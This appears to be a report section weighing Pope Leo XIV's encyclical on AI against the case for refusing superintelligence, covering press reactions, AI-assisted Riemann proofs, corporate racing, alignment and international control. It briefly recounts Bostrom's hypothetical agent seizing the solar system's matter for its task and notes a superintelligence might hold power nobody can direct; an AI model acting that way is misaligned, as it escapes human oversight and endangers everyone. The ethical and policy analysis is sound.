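Most news outlets reported the encyclical as a call for control over AI and the companies that make it. *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (Associated Press, via PBS News, 2026) opened with regulation and Leo's appeal to developers to put the common good before profit. It also reported that, within days of his election, he had called AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) compared the encyclical's effect with what Francis had done for climate change.

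The emphasis on regulation is fair to paragraph 5, but it leaves out Leo's warning that rules are not enough. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, published by the USCCB, conveys more of this by presenting the appeal as addressed to society as well as to governments and technology leaders. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, three academics at Australian Catholic University, focus on power in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*. They take Leo to argue that technology must serve humanity and not concentrate power or weaken human dignity.

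In the trade press, The Next Web's *Pope Leo XIV tells the Vatican to disarm AI* gave a sharper reading, reporting that Leo wanted to break up monopolistic control and had ruled out algorithmic warfare. That summary is reasonable, but the headline is wrong about the audience, since Leo was addressing everyone.

The word "disarm" confused or annoyed some readers. Vatican Observatory's *Encyclical Update* mentions harsh criticism of the phrase and blames outlets that had not read the text, since Leo defines his meaning in paragraph 110. This is a good answer to anyone who thought he wanted to abolish AI, but it is less helpful to someone who has read the definition and still wonders what a company should do. Aleteia's reading is more useful here because it takes disarming to mean refusing the logic of an arms race, and a company can at least check whether its own decisions follow that logic.

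People who worry about catastrophic risk had mixed feelings about the encyclical. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, welcomed it and hoped the Church would join a broad alliance against the "reckless way" in which leading companies gamble with humanity's future. He thought Leo understood many but not all of the risks, and warned that parts of the text complicated this hopeful reading. His hope is realistic if the alliance wants to end the AI race, but an alliance to prohibit superintelligence would need more than Leo has said.

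*What the Pope got wrong*, published by the AI publication Transformer, is harsher. It calls *Magnifica Humanitas* disappointing and its language soft compared with that of *Antiqua et Nova*, which at least discussed AGI and catastrophic risk. It cites a warning from Paolo Benanti, a Vatican adviser on AI, that nobody should permit the development of superintelligence "to proceed without sufficient oversight". Leo writes that technologies like AI need a new "spiritual, ethical and political framework", but the article complains that he does not supply one. It suggests that the head of an AI laboratory would probably be quite content with a lecture on data sovereignty and water consumption.

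Transformer is right that the encyclical says less than the note about the most dangerous systems, and the omission matters more because the encyclical has higher authority. But paragraph 110 would require more of a laboratory than the article acknowledges, since a company that gave up competing for dominance would have to change its whole strategy. Benanti's warning is also milder than it sounds, because it would allow superintelligence once there was enough oversight. The encyclical does not contradict the note on catastrophic risk, so a Catholic can still appeal to the note's statement that a danger to humanity's survival deserves serious attention.

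## Whether humanity may be surpassed by machines that are said not to think

Leo XIV never mentions superintelligence in *Magnifica Humanitas*, but he sounds as though he has it in mind when he writes in paragraph 126 that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Yet in paragraph 99 he says that AI imitates certain functions of human intelligence without understanding, and two Vatican departments had said much the same in *Antiqua et Nova*. These statements seem to be in tension. If machines only imitate thought, perhaps they cannot surpass people in any way that matters, and the case for refusing superintelligence would have nothing to refuse.

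The question is difficult mostly because "intelligence" can mean either what a system does or what a person is able to do as a person.

### What the Vatican means by intelligence

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education trace the engineers' sense of "intelligence" to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who organized a workshop on AI at Dartmouth in 1956. McCarthy wanted to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. The Turing test uses the same standard, since a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behavior from a human's. In paragraphs 10 and 11, the dicasteries call this view functional and object that it judges a system by its answers, no matter how the system arrived at them.

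Their own account starts from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that a single intelligence works in two ways (paragraph 14). *Ratio*, or reason, moves step by step towards a judgement. *Intellectus* is the inward grasp of a truth, which comes before argument and supports it. A girl uses *ratio* when she checks a geometry proof line by line, and *intellectus* when she suddenly sees why the angles have to add up.

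In paragraph 15, the dicasteries widen the idea well beyond reasoning to include willing, loving and desiring, along with the bodily functions connected to them. In 17 they add that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body. Their examples in paragraph 27 include an artisan who sees in raw material a form that others miss, and a friend who knows the right word to say. They also think that people want truth for its own sake, and that intelligence in the fullest sense includes savoring it. They quote the poet Paul Claudel: "intelligence is nothing without delight."

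A computer falls short of this standard whatever it scores on a test, because it has no body, no childhood and nothing it loves. But the dicasteries waver over whether the shortfall is permanent. In paragraph 30 they compare people with "current AI systems", and in 32 they write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. These statements describe the machines of early 2025 and may not hold for later ones. In paragraphs 12 and 31, however, they say that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that its confinement to a logical and mathematical framework inherently limits it. The claim that the shortfall is permanent rests on a view of what a person is, so no benchmark could confirm or refute it.

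### Why performance is enough

Superintelligence, as defined earlier, concerns only performance, and so do the main fears about it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The agent turns the solar system into computing hardware to gain more power for the task, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The story only requires the agent to be extremely good at acquiring matter and building computers out of it, not to understand prime numbers or take pleasure in the result.

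More ordinary objections also don't depend on whether the machine thinks. An employer who replaces a translator with a program does so because its translations are good enough, whether or not it understands the sentences.

The dicasteries concede in paragraph 3 that AI can produce new work with a speed and skill that often "rivals or surpasses" what people can do, and in paragraph 9 that it can even supersede people in fields such as image recognition and medical diagnosis. They could therefore oppose superintelligence without revising their claim that machines do not think.

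Other objections do depend on whether machines understand. In paragraph 39 the dicasteries reserve moral agency for human beings, because only a person acts freely, listens to conscience and accepts the consequences. That supports their rule that doctors must not leave treatment decisions to AI. If someone built a machine with a real conscience, the rule would need another defense. So the claim that AI cannot think strengthens the case against handing decisions to it but adds nothing to the argument that AI is dangerous. It could even weaken that argument if readers assume that a machine that cannot think cannot outwit them.

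### Two proofs from the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim that AI merely imitates, because people there can say exactly what counts as success.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that prime numbers look random, but that under the hypothesis their distribution never strays too far from the pattern mathematicians expect. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's AI model. He released no readable paper, only 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

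People who maintain and use Lean checked the proof within a day and certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs accepted the proof.

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version that sets a looser limit on how far the primes can deviate from their expected distribution. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). It uses hidden connections between existing concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis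 of well-known ideas".

Judged as performance, this is very strong. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. "Imitation" in its everyday sense is a poor word for what the machines did, because it suggests a fake or a copy. A valid proof is genuine whoever or whatever wrote it, and nobody had published one for Claude to copy. The dicasteries write in paragraph 8 that most AI systems rely on statistical inference and not on logical deduction. That may well describe how Claude found its steps, but the result was an enormous deduction. If AI imitates a function of intelligence here, it does so roughly as an aircraft imitates a bird, by doing the same thing in another way, and an imitation of that kind can outperform the original.

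The proofs are not evidence that superintelligence has arrived. Alpöge was working alongside the model, although *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians are also examining a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so people may have been close to a proof themselves. Williams points out that the ability may not carry over to less abstract work, so a model that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics could still struggle to plan a wedding.

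At first sight, the Riemann proof looks like *ratio* with no *intellectus*, or understanding, at all. It would fill about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first gave the length as 250,000 pages but later admitted that was a joke. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett also quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that people should be able to share a proof, follow it and gain insight from it, which they so far cannot do with this one.

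All this does not establish the Vatican's view, because Buzzard, De Toffoli and Duede are talking about what *people* understand, not whether Claude grasped why the theorem is true. Unreadable code does not settle that question, since a brilliant mathematician can also leave notes that nobody else can follow.

The quasi-Riemann proof might seem to show that the model does understand, since finding a connection between old ideas that every expert had missed is close to what mathematicians usually mean by insight. If a doctoral student had done it, no examiner would doubt that she understood her subject. But the examiner would also know that she is human and that her mind works much like his own, which he cannot assume of a model. Two people who agree on every line of the proof can still disagree about whether the model understands it. Someone who thinks understanding just is the ability to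 find such connections will say it does, while someone who thinks, with the dicasteries, that understanding requires a living person who is drawn to the truth will say it doesn't. Both results are therefore compatible with paragraph 99, but neither supports it.

### "Replaced or surpassed"

Leo grants in paragraph 99 that machines already outdo people at some things. Even a pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic. The sentence in paragraph 126 therefore cannot mean that people must remain better than machines at every task, though that is the easiest way to misread it.

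An opponent of superintelligence could read Leo more narrowly, as allowing machines to surpass people at some tasks but never at all of them. This reading would fit both paragraphs, and it would amount to a ban on superintelligence in nearly the words of its definition. But it needs some sign that Leo was thinking about how many tasks machines can do, and this part of the encyclical is about something else.

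In paragraphs 112 to 128, Leo defends human limits and criticizes the transhumanist wish to escape them. Many transhumanists see humanity as a stage on the way to something better. When Leo says there that humanity must never be surpassed, he is most naturally read as denying that a more capable being would be worth more than a human being, or that its abilities would become the measure of human worth. This reading also fits the encyclical's aim of judging technical progress by human dignity.

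A third possible reading is that Leo means people must remain the ones who decide. "Replaced" suggests this more than "surpassed" does, and other parts of the encyclical support it. Leo denies that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, and he insists that people not leave lethal decisions to AI. This is a weaker reading of paragraph 126, because a discussion of limits and transhumanism is mainly about what human beings are and only indirectly about who holds office. Some of it follows from the second reading anyway. If human dignity is the measure of progress, someone has to apply that measure, and on the Vatican's account only human beings have the conscience to do so. A government that left its final decisions to a machine would therefore keep the measure only in name, because it would have given up the judgement needed to apply it.

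So the context favors the reading about worth, with a consequence for decisions. That reading supports opponents of superintelligence less than the wording seems to. The dicasteries write in paragraph 34 that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, and that it remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person who can no longer use his abilities. If that is true, no machine could surpass humanity in dignity, however well it performed, so "must never" has to apply to conduct. People break the rule when they treat other people as obsolete, which a manager can do without any AI.

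### The argument from limits

The defense of limits in *Magnifica Humanitas* continues Francis's complaint in *Laudate Deum* about the idea of a human being without limits. The argument goes roughly as follows, though its wording and order are a reconstruction that also draws on *Antiqua et Nova*.

1. Having a body, depending on other people, falling ill and dying are part of being human, and are not simply design faults.
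2. People learn much of what matters most to them through these limits.
3. Transhumanists regard the limits as faults and want technology to remove them.
4. People who think this way will tend to rank human beings by how far they have escaped the limits, and so to value the weakest least.
5. Nobody should build a technology in order to carry out a view that ranks human beings like that.
6. People should therefore refuse projects whose purpose is to leave the human condition behind.

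*Antiqua et Nova* supports the second premise in its paragraph 33, which says that people can learn much from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a simple sunset. Many people who have been seriously ill would agree, but that does not make the illness good. The parents of a sick child would immediately give up the lesson for a cure.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. It is a prediction about how people with certain beliefs will come to treat others, and many transhumanists would reject it. They would say that they want to cure blindness because they care about blind people, and that people who call blindness a valuable limit are usually sighted.

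The obvious objection to the whole argument is that respecting limits would seem to mean rejecting medicine, which pushes them back. Anesthetics remove pain that people once had to bear. Vaccines give children an immunity that no one is born with, so medicine does more than restore what nature provided.

Leo plainly doesn't want that conclusion, since he says in paragraph 4 that technology has greatly improved people's lives. He could reply, consistently with his encyclical, that relieving a particular suffering differs from treating limitation itself as something to eliminate. A woman with a new hip can walk to the shops again, but she still needs her neighbors and will still die, and her surgeon does not think less of her for either. Transhumanists, as Leo sees them, want her to become a creature that neither needs neighbors nor dies.

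This distinction is reasonable, but it separates motives better than products. If a company developed a pill that added forty healthy years to life, one patient might take it to see her grandchildren grow up, and another because he finds mortality humiliating. The argument from limits is relevant to the second patient's motive, but it does not settle whether a regulator should license the pill.

The same difficulty is greater with superintelligence, because building it changes nobody's body. A researcher could accept all her limits and want superintelligence for that reason. She knows that doctors overlook things and that scientists die with their work unfinished, and she wants help. A man who takes dozens of supplements a day in the hope of living forever may fully accept transhumanism and have no interest in AI. Rejecting transhumanism therefore does not commit anyone to rejecting superintelligence.

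An opponent could try to close the gap by looking at effects instead of motives. People who lived alongside a machine that did everything better might come to think of themselves as surpassed in the sense Leo forbids, whatever its builders believed.

Mathematicians have already begun to experience this. Yates thinks people will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He compares the feeling to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has gone. De Toffoli and Duede say that aspiring mathematicians are particularly worried that the field may no longer need them. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao had proposed that mathematicians give less honor to whoever proves a theorem first and more to those who digest and explain proofs.

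Tao's proposal makes sense for now, while nobody can read the Riemann proof. It would not help for long against superintelligence, which by definition would also be better at explaining. Each time people retreated to a task that machines could not yet do, they would again be basing their worth on a skill that a machine would eventually acquire.

In the Vatican's account of intelligence, understanding is good in itself. A person who finally saw why the Riemann hypothesis is true would lose nothing if a machine had got there first, and no machine could understand it for her. Yates retells an old story in which a student asks Euclid what he will gain from learning geometry. Euclid has a servant give him three coins and then throws him out. People could keep Euclid's attitude while machines did all the proving, but most people earn their living and their standing by being good at something. Whether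 they would still believe in their own worth once that stopped depends on how societies change, which the argument from limits does not cover.

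## Whether superintelligence can be separated from the pursuit of power

Francis's critique of the technocratic paradigm fits the race for the most capable AI model better than it fits the model that wins. To get from the critique to refusing superintelligence, an opponent has to show that the race and the machine belong together, so that nobody could have the machine without the disordered pursuit of power that drives the race. No pope has made that argument, but a reader can reconstruct it from *Laudato Si'* and *Magnifica Humanitas*:

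1. Pursuing power as its own justification is disordered.
2. The pursuit of superintelligence is a pursuit of that kind.
3. Nobody can detach the resulting system from the aim that produced it.
4. People should refuse what they cannot detach from a disordered aim.

If all four premises are true, people should refuse superintelligence whoever builds it and however well it works.

The argument starts from Francis's complaint in paragraph 105 that people do not think about power in terms of responsibility. He does not condemn power as such. A surgeon, for example, spends ten years gaining power over tumors, but she uses it for her patients and would stop if operating would harm them.

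The last premise is reasonable if "cannot detach" is meant literally. Nobody can turn a thumbscrew to another purpose, because all it does is hurt people. But Roman armies built many roads for conquest, and traders used them after the legions had gone. A bad original motive is therefore not enough to condemn a thing. The argument depends on what the builders of superintelligence want and on whether their machine could be separated from the pursuit of power, as the roads were from conquest.

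### Cures, prosperity and the race

The people who run the leading AI companies say they want to help. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put health first among the benefits he hoped for and included an end to poverty. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI, his company, buys enormous amounts of computing power because it believes in "universal prosperity". OpenAI also expects its foundation to invest at least $1 billion within a year in several areas, including curing diseases.

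If these people are sincere, the premise about motives does not hold for them, because someone who wants power over cancer to cure it is not treating power as its own justification. The money matters somewhat too, but it doesn't explain why the company builds ever more powerful models.

The premise fits some governments better. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by saying that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and promises that winning will bring a new era of human flourishing. That promise is close to the belief Francis rejected, that goodness flows automatically from power. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), federal agencies have followed the plan with new standards, grants and executive actions, so the goal of dominance has influenced policy. An official could answer that the country needs the lead for its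 security, but security is among the norms that Francis thought were insufficient by themselves.

When Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, Christopher Olah acknowledged that every frontier laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). He named the need to make money and stay at the front of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He said these incentives will always influence the staff, however sincere they are, so the laboratories need critics who are not subject to them.

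Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone*, sets Olah's admission beside Amodei's statement that AI companies are themselves "the next tier of risk" and that leaders like him should not decide the technology's future. Both men had good reason to say the opposite, which makes them more believable. But Olah said only that the incentives *sometimes* conflict with doing right, not that they always win. A judge with a large mortgage has an incentive to take bribes but may never take one. Olah's admission is a good reply to a company that asks for trust because it means well, but it does not show that the company's real aim is power.

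Even when a company has a good aim, racing a rival can lead it to make decisions that do not serve that aim. A patient does not care which company finds the cure. Amodei himself points out that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed and that experiments on people can take years, so a company that cuts its safety tests by a month to beat a rival also looking for cures has done very little for patients. The company may fear, perhaps rightly, that the rival would misuse the lead, but then it is basing its decision on who will hold power.

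There is also evidence that superintelligence can be separated from the pursuit of power. Umphrey (2026), in *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that in March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow its model Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The designation barred the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products. A company that cared only about control, efficiency and profit would probably have given in. However, the dispute was about how customers may use a model, and a company can restrict this while building the next model as fast as it can.

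In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that if companies in democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would carry on. He cannot see how anyone could convince those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable and there is no way to enforce a halt. Quartz took the essay to mean that nobody in the AI race can be trusted to slow it down.

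Amodei may well be a reluctant racer, one of those who race because others do, though they would all prefer not to. Such people are not pursuing power as its own justification, so the argument as worded does not apply to them. An opponent of superintelligence can repair it with Francis's phrase "alleged necessity", and say that it is disordered to pursue power when necessity, utility or security is the only norm. The repaired argument covers much of the race, including the part run by people with good aims, because a good aim does not excuse decisions that it no longer governs.

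But this repair makes the argument's next step harder to defend. Spectators who stand because the front row is standing would all sit if a steward made the front row sit. Similarly, if competition spoils the pursuit of superintelligence, an agreement that everyone trusted could end the competition and leave the technology, so that people could pursue superintelligence without pursuing power.

### Hanby's doubt about redirection

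Hanby, a philosopher of science at the Catholic University of America when he wrote about *Laudato Si'* in 2015, gives a reason to think that no such agreement would address the underlying problem. He accepts that people often seek control "with the best of intent and for noble ends", and points out that Francis Bacon proposed his new science in the name of charity. But he thinks the drive to control is part of modern science's way of knowing, whatever scientists want, so their good motives don't count against his reading.

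Hanby starts from Aristotle, who held that a natural thing has an end of its own. An acorn grows into an oak whether or not anyone needs timber, while a table has only the purpose its maker gave it. From the seventeenth century, he argues, scientists came to treat nature as if it had been made, like the table. They learned about a thing by taking it apart and seeing what they could get it to do, and they judged whether their knowledge was true by whether the experiment worked.

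If the truth about a thing is whatever people can do with it, they can find the limits of what is possible only by crossing the present ones. Hanby calls the result a "perpetual war against the given limitations of nature". Anyone who holds back seems to be giving up on reason itself, so people find it hard to resist the idea that whatever can be done must be done.

AI fits this account rather well. Hanby writes that if changing one thing produces a second, and the second makes a third experiment possible, the experimenter never needs to ask what any of them is. Olah said that people grow AI models rather than engineer them like airplanes, and that the models remain in important ways mysterious to those who train them. A company can therefore keep training larger models because the scores keep rising, without knowing what it has made. Superintelligence would take this as far as it can go,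 since it would be a machine for finding out what can be done in every field at once.

On this reading, a better owner or a code of ethics would not change much. Hanby warns that a religious idea of creation, if added to the modern picture of nature, will become one of the "moral add-ons destined to be bowled over by the technological imperative". The same would presumably happen to an AI company's ethics code. In a footnote, he says he has less confidence than Francis in the law's power to restrain technology.

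But all this counts equally against MRI scanners, which Hanby does not want to give up. He grants that technical development has benefited people in countless ways, and he hopes to fit the "genuine gains" of science into a larger wisdom. If those gains can survive a change of outlook, he would need a further reason to think that superintelligence could not. He also says that people can still act freely, though it is often difficult. Governments did so when they banned chemical weapons, which chemists were able to make.

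His doubt about law also counts against refusal, because a ban on superintelligence would be a law, and companies might disregard it too. He proposes a rebirth of natural philosophy and metaphysics instead, which no parliament can enact. He does explain why old habits may return when people try to redirect AI. His smartphone example supports at least this point. Nobody knew they wanted one twenty years earlier, and people rebuilt their social lives around it before they had time to think. But they could have taken that time without deciding never to have phones.

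### Criteria built into the design

Leo's position lies between Hanby's and the view that technology is a neutral tool. In *Magnifica Humanitas* he says that innovations such as AI can in themselves serve people (paragraph 93), but also that some systems embody wrong criteria by design (104). These statements are consistent because a kind of technology can be useful even if particular examples of it are bad by design. Suppose a hospital bought a program that ranked patients for surgery by their future earnings. Giving the program to a charity would not help if it still ranked patients that way. Engineers would have to remove the criterion, which would make it a different program.

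Some systems cannot be detached from their aims. Superintelligence does not at first seem to be one of them, because its definition specifies how well it performs but not what it is for. An opponent of superintelligence can answer that outperforming people at everything is itself a criterion, and that engineers who removed it would no longer be building superintelligence.

The economist Daron Acemoglu comes close to this in an essay for Social Europe. He welcomes the encyclical but thinks Leo did not go far enough on the most important question, what engineers should design AI to do. Acemoglu objects that the whole industry aims to mimic human abilities and automate human tasks, with the goal of building a general intelligence that can do everything a person can. Changing the owner would not meet his objection, because a cooperative that built the same machine would have the same goal.

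This is the best support there is for the claim about inseparability, but it links superintelligence to having power rather than to pursuing power for its own sake. A system that planned, persuaded and invented better than anyone would give enormous power to whoever directed it, or hold that power itself if nobody could direct it. Engineers cannot design this away, so superintelligence does seem inseparable from power. But a woman who inherits a fortune has power over her neighbors without ever having been greedy. Her neighbors may still have good reason to worry, and they would want to know what she values and who can stop her.

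### Alignment and a morality "determined by a few"

AI researchers would try to set the machine's values through alignment. An aligned superintelligence would not turn against people to pursue a goal of its own, which would remove one of the main reasons to fear it.

Leo does not think alignment is enough. In paragraph 107 he objects to a morality "determined by a few". He also asks that people be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and hold them to "shared standards of social justice".

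Anthropic's practice shows how demanding this is. The company trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values the model should have. According to Umphrey, the philosopher Amanda Askell is its primary author, and Anthropic sought the Church's advice on it. Asking for advice is a step towards open discussion, but it gives a bishop much less influence than the power to strike out a sentence would. Olah agrees with part of Leo's point. He told the Vatican audience that the choice of a model's character is a question for religion, philosophy and society at large, but he did not say that society should have the last word.

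It also matters whose values the system follows. If it obeyed its operator, good alignment would make the operator's power nearly complete, because the system would never refuse an order the way human soldiers and clerks sometimes do. If it followed values its developers chose, a few people in one decade might decide matters for everyone born later. Hanby quotes the writer C. S. Lewis on a similar danger. Lewis thought that a generation that gains the power to make its descendants what it pleases leaves them weaker, even if it also leaves them wonderful machines, because it has already decided how they will use the machines.

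Umphrey reports that Anthropic wants Claude's understanding of ethics to eventually exceed Anthropic's own. That might keep the mistakes of the 2020s from becoming permanent. But when Claude made a moral judgment people didn't share, they could not easily tell whether it was an insight they had not yet reached or a fault in the machine, and they would have to assume one or the other without proof.

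Umphrey takes Leo to mean that AI must be under human political authority because the idea of putting moral capacity into a machine is a category error. Leo does deny elsewhere in the encyclical that AI has a conscience, but his passage on alignment is milder. He says there that people cannot be satisfied with *merely* calling for alignment, so he wants something in addition to it. A system might meet his condition if many people had debated its values and could still change them. Alignment helps with the worry about power only if those people have a real say in the system's values.

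### Access, ownership and control

Altman sees two futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold the power "in a decentralized way". He prefers the second, and wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he omits a third possibility, a range of competing providers.

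People can have access to a technology without controlling it, just as every family in a town may drink from the water company's pipes while the company sets the price and can shut off the supply. Altman goes beyond access when he writes that key decisions about AI should be made democratically and not only by laboratories, but he names no decision that OpenAI would give up. He also expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other laboratories to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. If a public authority could decide when such a period began and ended, he would have met a large part of Leo's objection.

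Public ownership would not be enough, since a government that wanted global dominance would pursue it through its own laboratory. Shared control among many countries is more promising. Francis writes in paragraph 104 that it is "extremely risky" for a small part of humanity to hold so much power. An international institution could agree on its purposes before building anything, give the people affected a way to stop the work, and take as long as it needed. Such an institution would not treat power as its own justification, so the reconstructed argument would not apply to it.

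No such institution exists, but the argument is that *nobody* could separate superintelligence from a disordered aim, so even a hypothetical builder who plausibly could is enough to refute it. An opponent might retreat to the practical claim that only competitors in a race would ever pay for superintelligence. Amodei's remark that "powerful market forces" drive the development of AI gives this some support. European governments fund CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, out of little more than curiosity, but AI companies spend far more. If the opponent is right, though, governments would hardly need to forbid superintelligence, because they could remove the prospect of profit and dominance and the money would go elsewhere.

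A harder problem is that someone would still have to run the system. Delegates from a hundred countries might meet twice a year, while a few dozen engineers worked with it every day and understood it better than any delegate. Those engineers could end up with the power that the institution was supposed to share. The countries therefore have a reason to insist on inspections and the ability to shut the system down, and a reason not to build it if neither would work.

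### Specialized tools under human decision

Acemoglu wants AI that complements people. In the future he describes in Social Europe, an electrician uses AI to find a fault, a nurse consults it about a patient's symptoms, and a teacher adapts lessons to each pupil. He argues that people learn from a few examples while AI needs enormous amounts of data, and that such different kinds of intelligence achieve more by working together than by one imitating the other. He compares them to the Chicago Bulls of the 1990s, who won championships because Michael Jordan and his teammates had different skills.

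That comparison is less convincing now. Acemoglu's claim that AI has yet to show genuine creativity is difficult to maintain since OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which according to Quanta Magazine relies on hidden links between familiar ideas. And a machine that was good at everything would not need teammates. But Acemoglu has another reason that does not depend on AI's limits. He writes that four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top and hollowed out middle-skill work. For billions of people in poorer countries, a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty. Olah similarly worries that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains from AI around the world.

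Suleyman (2025), who leads Microsoft AI, describes a similar program in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He promises systems that work on particular problems, mostly within one domain, and with limits on what they can do by themselves. He says he is not trying to beat all humans at all tasks, so what he calls "humanist superintelligence" is not superintelligence in the usual sense. His main example is a system that diagnoses difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It got 85 percent of them right, while doctors got about 20 percent at most.

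A redirected program could combine these ideas with Francis's call in *Laudato Si'* for technology aimed at people's concrete problems. Nurses, farmers or teachers would name a problem, and engineers would build a tool for it that could not act outside its field. A person with the time and authority to overrule the tool would make the decisions that affect other people. Funders would judge the tool by whether the nurse's patients did better, for example, rather than by its score on tests of general ability. Acemoglu also proposes antitrust action against the dominant platforms, public money for tools that complement workers, and rights for workers and citizens over the data the systems use.

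Keeping the decision human would be hard. On cases like those in Microsoft's test, a doctor who overruled the program would usually be wrong, and after a few such mistakes most doctors would approve whatever it proposed. Their judgement would still matter for questions that no diagnosis can answer, such as whether a woman of eighty-five wants another operation.

Such a program would rule out superintelligence only if it restricted the models as well as the products. Microsoft calls its diagnostic system an "orchestrator" because it coordinates other AI models. A company could sell a hundred specialized tools like this and keep training a more powerful general model to run them. Or it could connect the tools until together they outperformed people at nearly everything, even if nobody had decided to build a superintelligence.

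Suleyman rejects talk of a race, but he admits that his team works under "immense competitive pressure" and that less safe systems may develop faster. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the company as joining the race while putting human control ahead of maximum capability. Competition would be less of a threat to the company's good intentions if the law limited how capable and how general any company's models could become, and what companies could connect them to. Nobody could build superintelligence while such a law was in force, and legislators could pass it without deciding that superintelligence is wrong in itself.

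Some Catholic critics think that redirection concedes too much. Compact's *What Pope Leo Should Have Said About AI* accuses the encyclical of treating generative AI as inevitable, though people have been able to buy large language models for less than four years, and suggests that this could be an age of resistance instead. The complaint is fair insofar as Francis's critique doesn't oblige anyone to accept a technology because it has arrived. But resisting all generative AI would also take away the nurse's assistant. A legal limit on general models would let people refuse superintelligence and judge the smaller tools one at a time.

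The limit would delay some cures, and some patients would die waiting for them, if Amodei is right that the larger gains need a system able to do nearly everything a biologist does. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than a tool that only analyzes data. He acknowledges that narrow programs can achieve a great deal, and praises AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. Regulators might allow a system that was superhuman at biology and nothing else. But a biologist also writes software, orders supplies, reads statistics and persuades colleagues to help, and regulators would have to decide how many of those things the system could learn to do better than people.

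## Unforeseeable and irreversible harm as a reason to halt

A legal limit on general AI models would make some patients wait longer for cures, so its proponents must justify the delay. Francis offers a justification in *Laudato Si'* that does not depend on developers' motives or on who owns the AI. People may stop a project that could do grave and irreversible harm, even without proof that it will. Francis wrote this rule for environmental damage, and this report extends it to superintelligence.

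### The rule in paragraphs 186 and 187

Francis starts from the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse them from taking cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage". He goes further, writing that people should halt or modify a project if "objective information suggests that serious and irreversible damage may result", even without "indisputable proof". The developer must then provide "objective and conclusive demonstrations" that the activity will not seriously harm the environment or those who live in it.

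The Rio text does not shift the burden of proof in this way. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) contrasts it with the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, in which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists put the burden on whoever proposes the activity. Francis quotes Rio, but his position is closer to Wingspread. His trigger is narrower than either, though, because he requires damage that is both serious and irreversible, while Rio requires only one or the other. A halt is also harder to lift than to impose, because only irreversible damage starts it, but the developer must then rule out serious harm of any kind.

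Francis says the rule protects vulnerable people who have little ability to defend their interests or assemble "incontrovertible evidence". Villagers downstream of a mine, for example, cannot afford the hydrologists that the mining company employs. People outside an AI company are in much the same position, because the company has the model, the test results and most of the people who can interpret them.

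In paragraph 187 Francis adds that this does not mean opposing every innovation that could improve people's lives. But he says profit cannot be the only criterion, and everyone with an interest in a project should take part in reassessing it when significant new information appears. In paragraph 183 he says assessment should be part of a project from the start and give the local population a special place at the table, which for superintelligence would be everyone.

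### What counts as objective information

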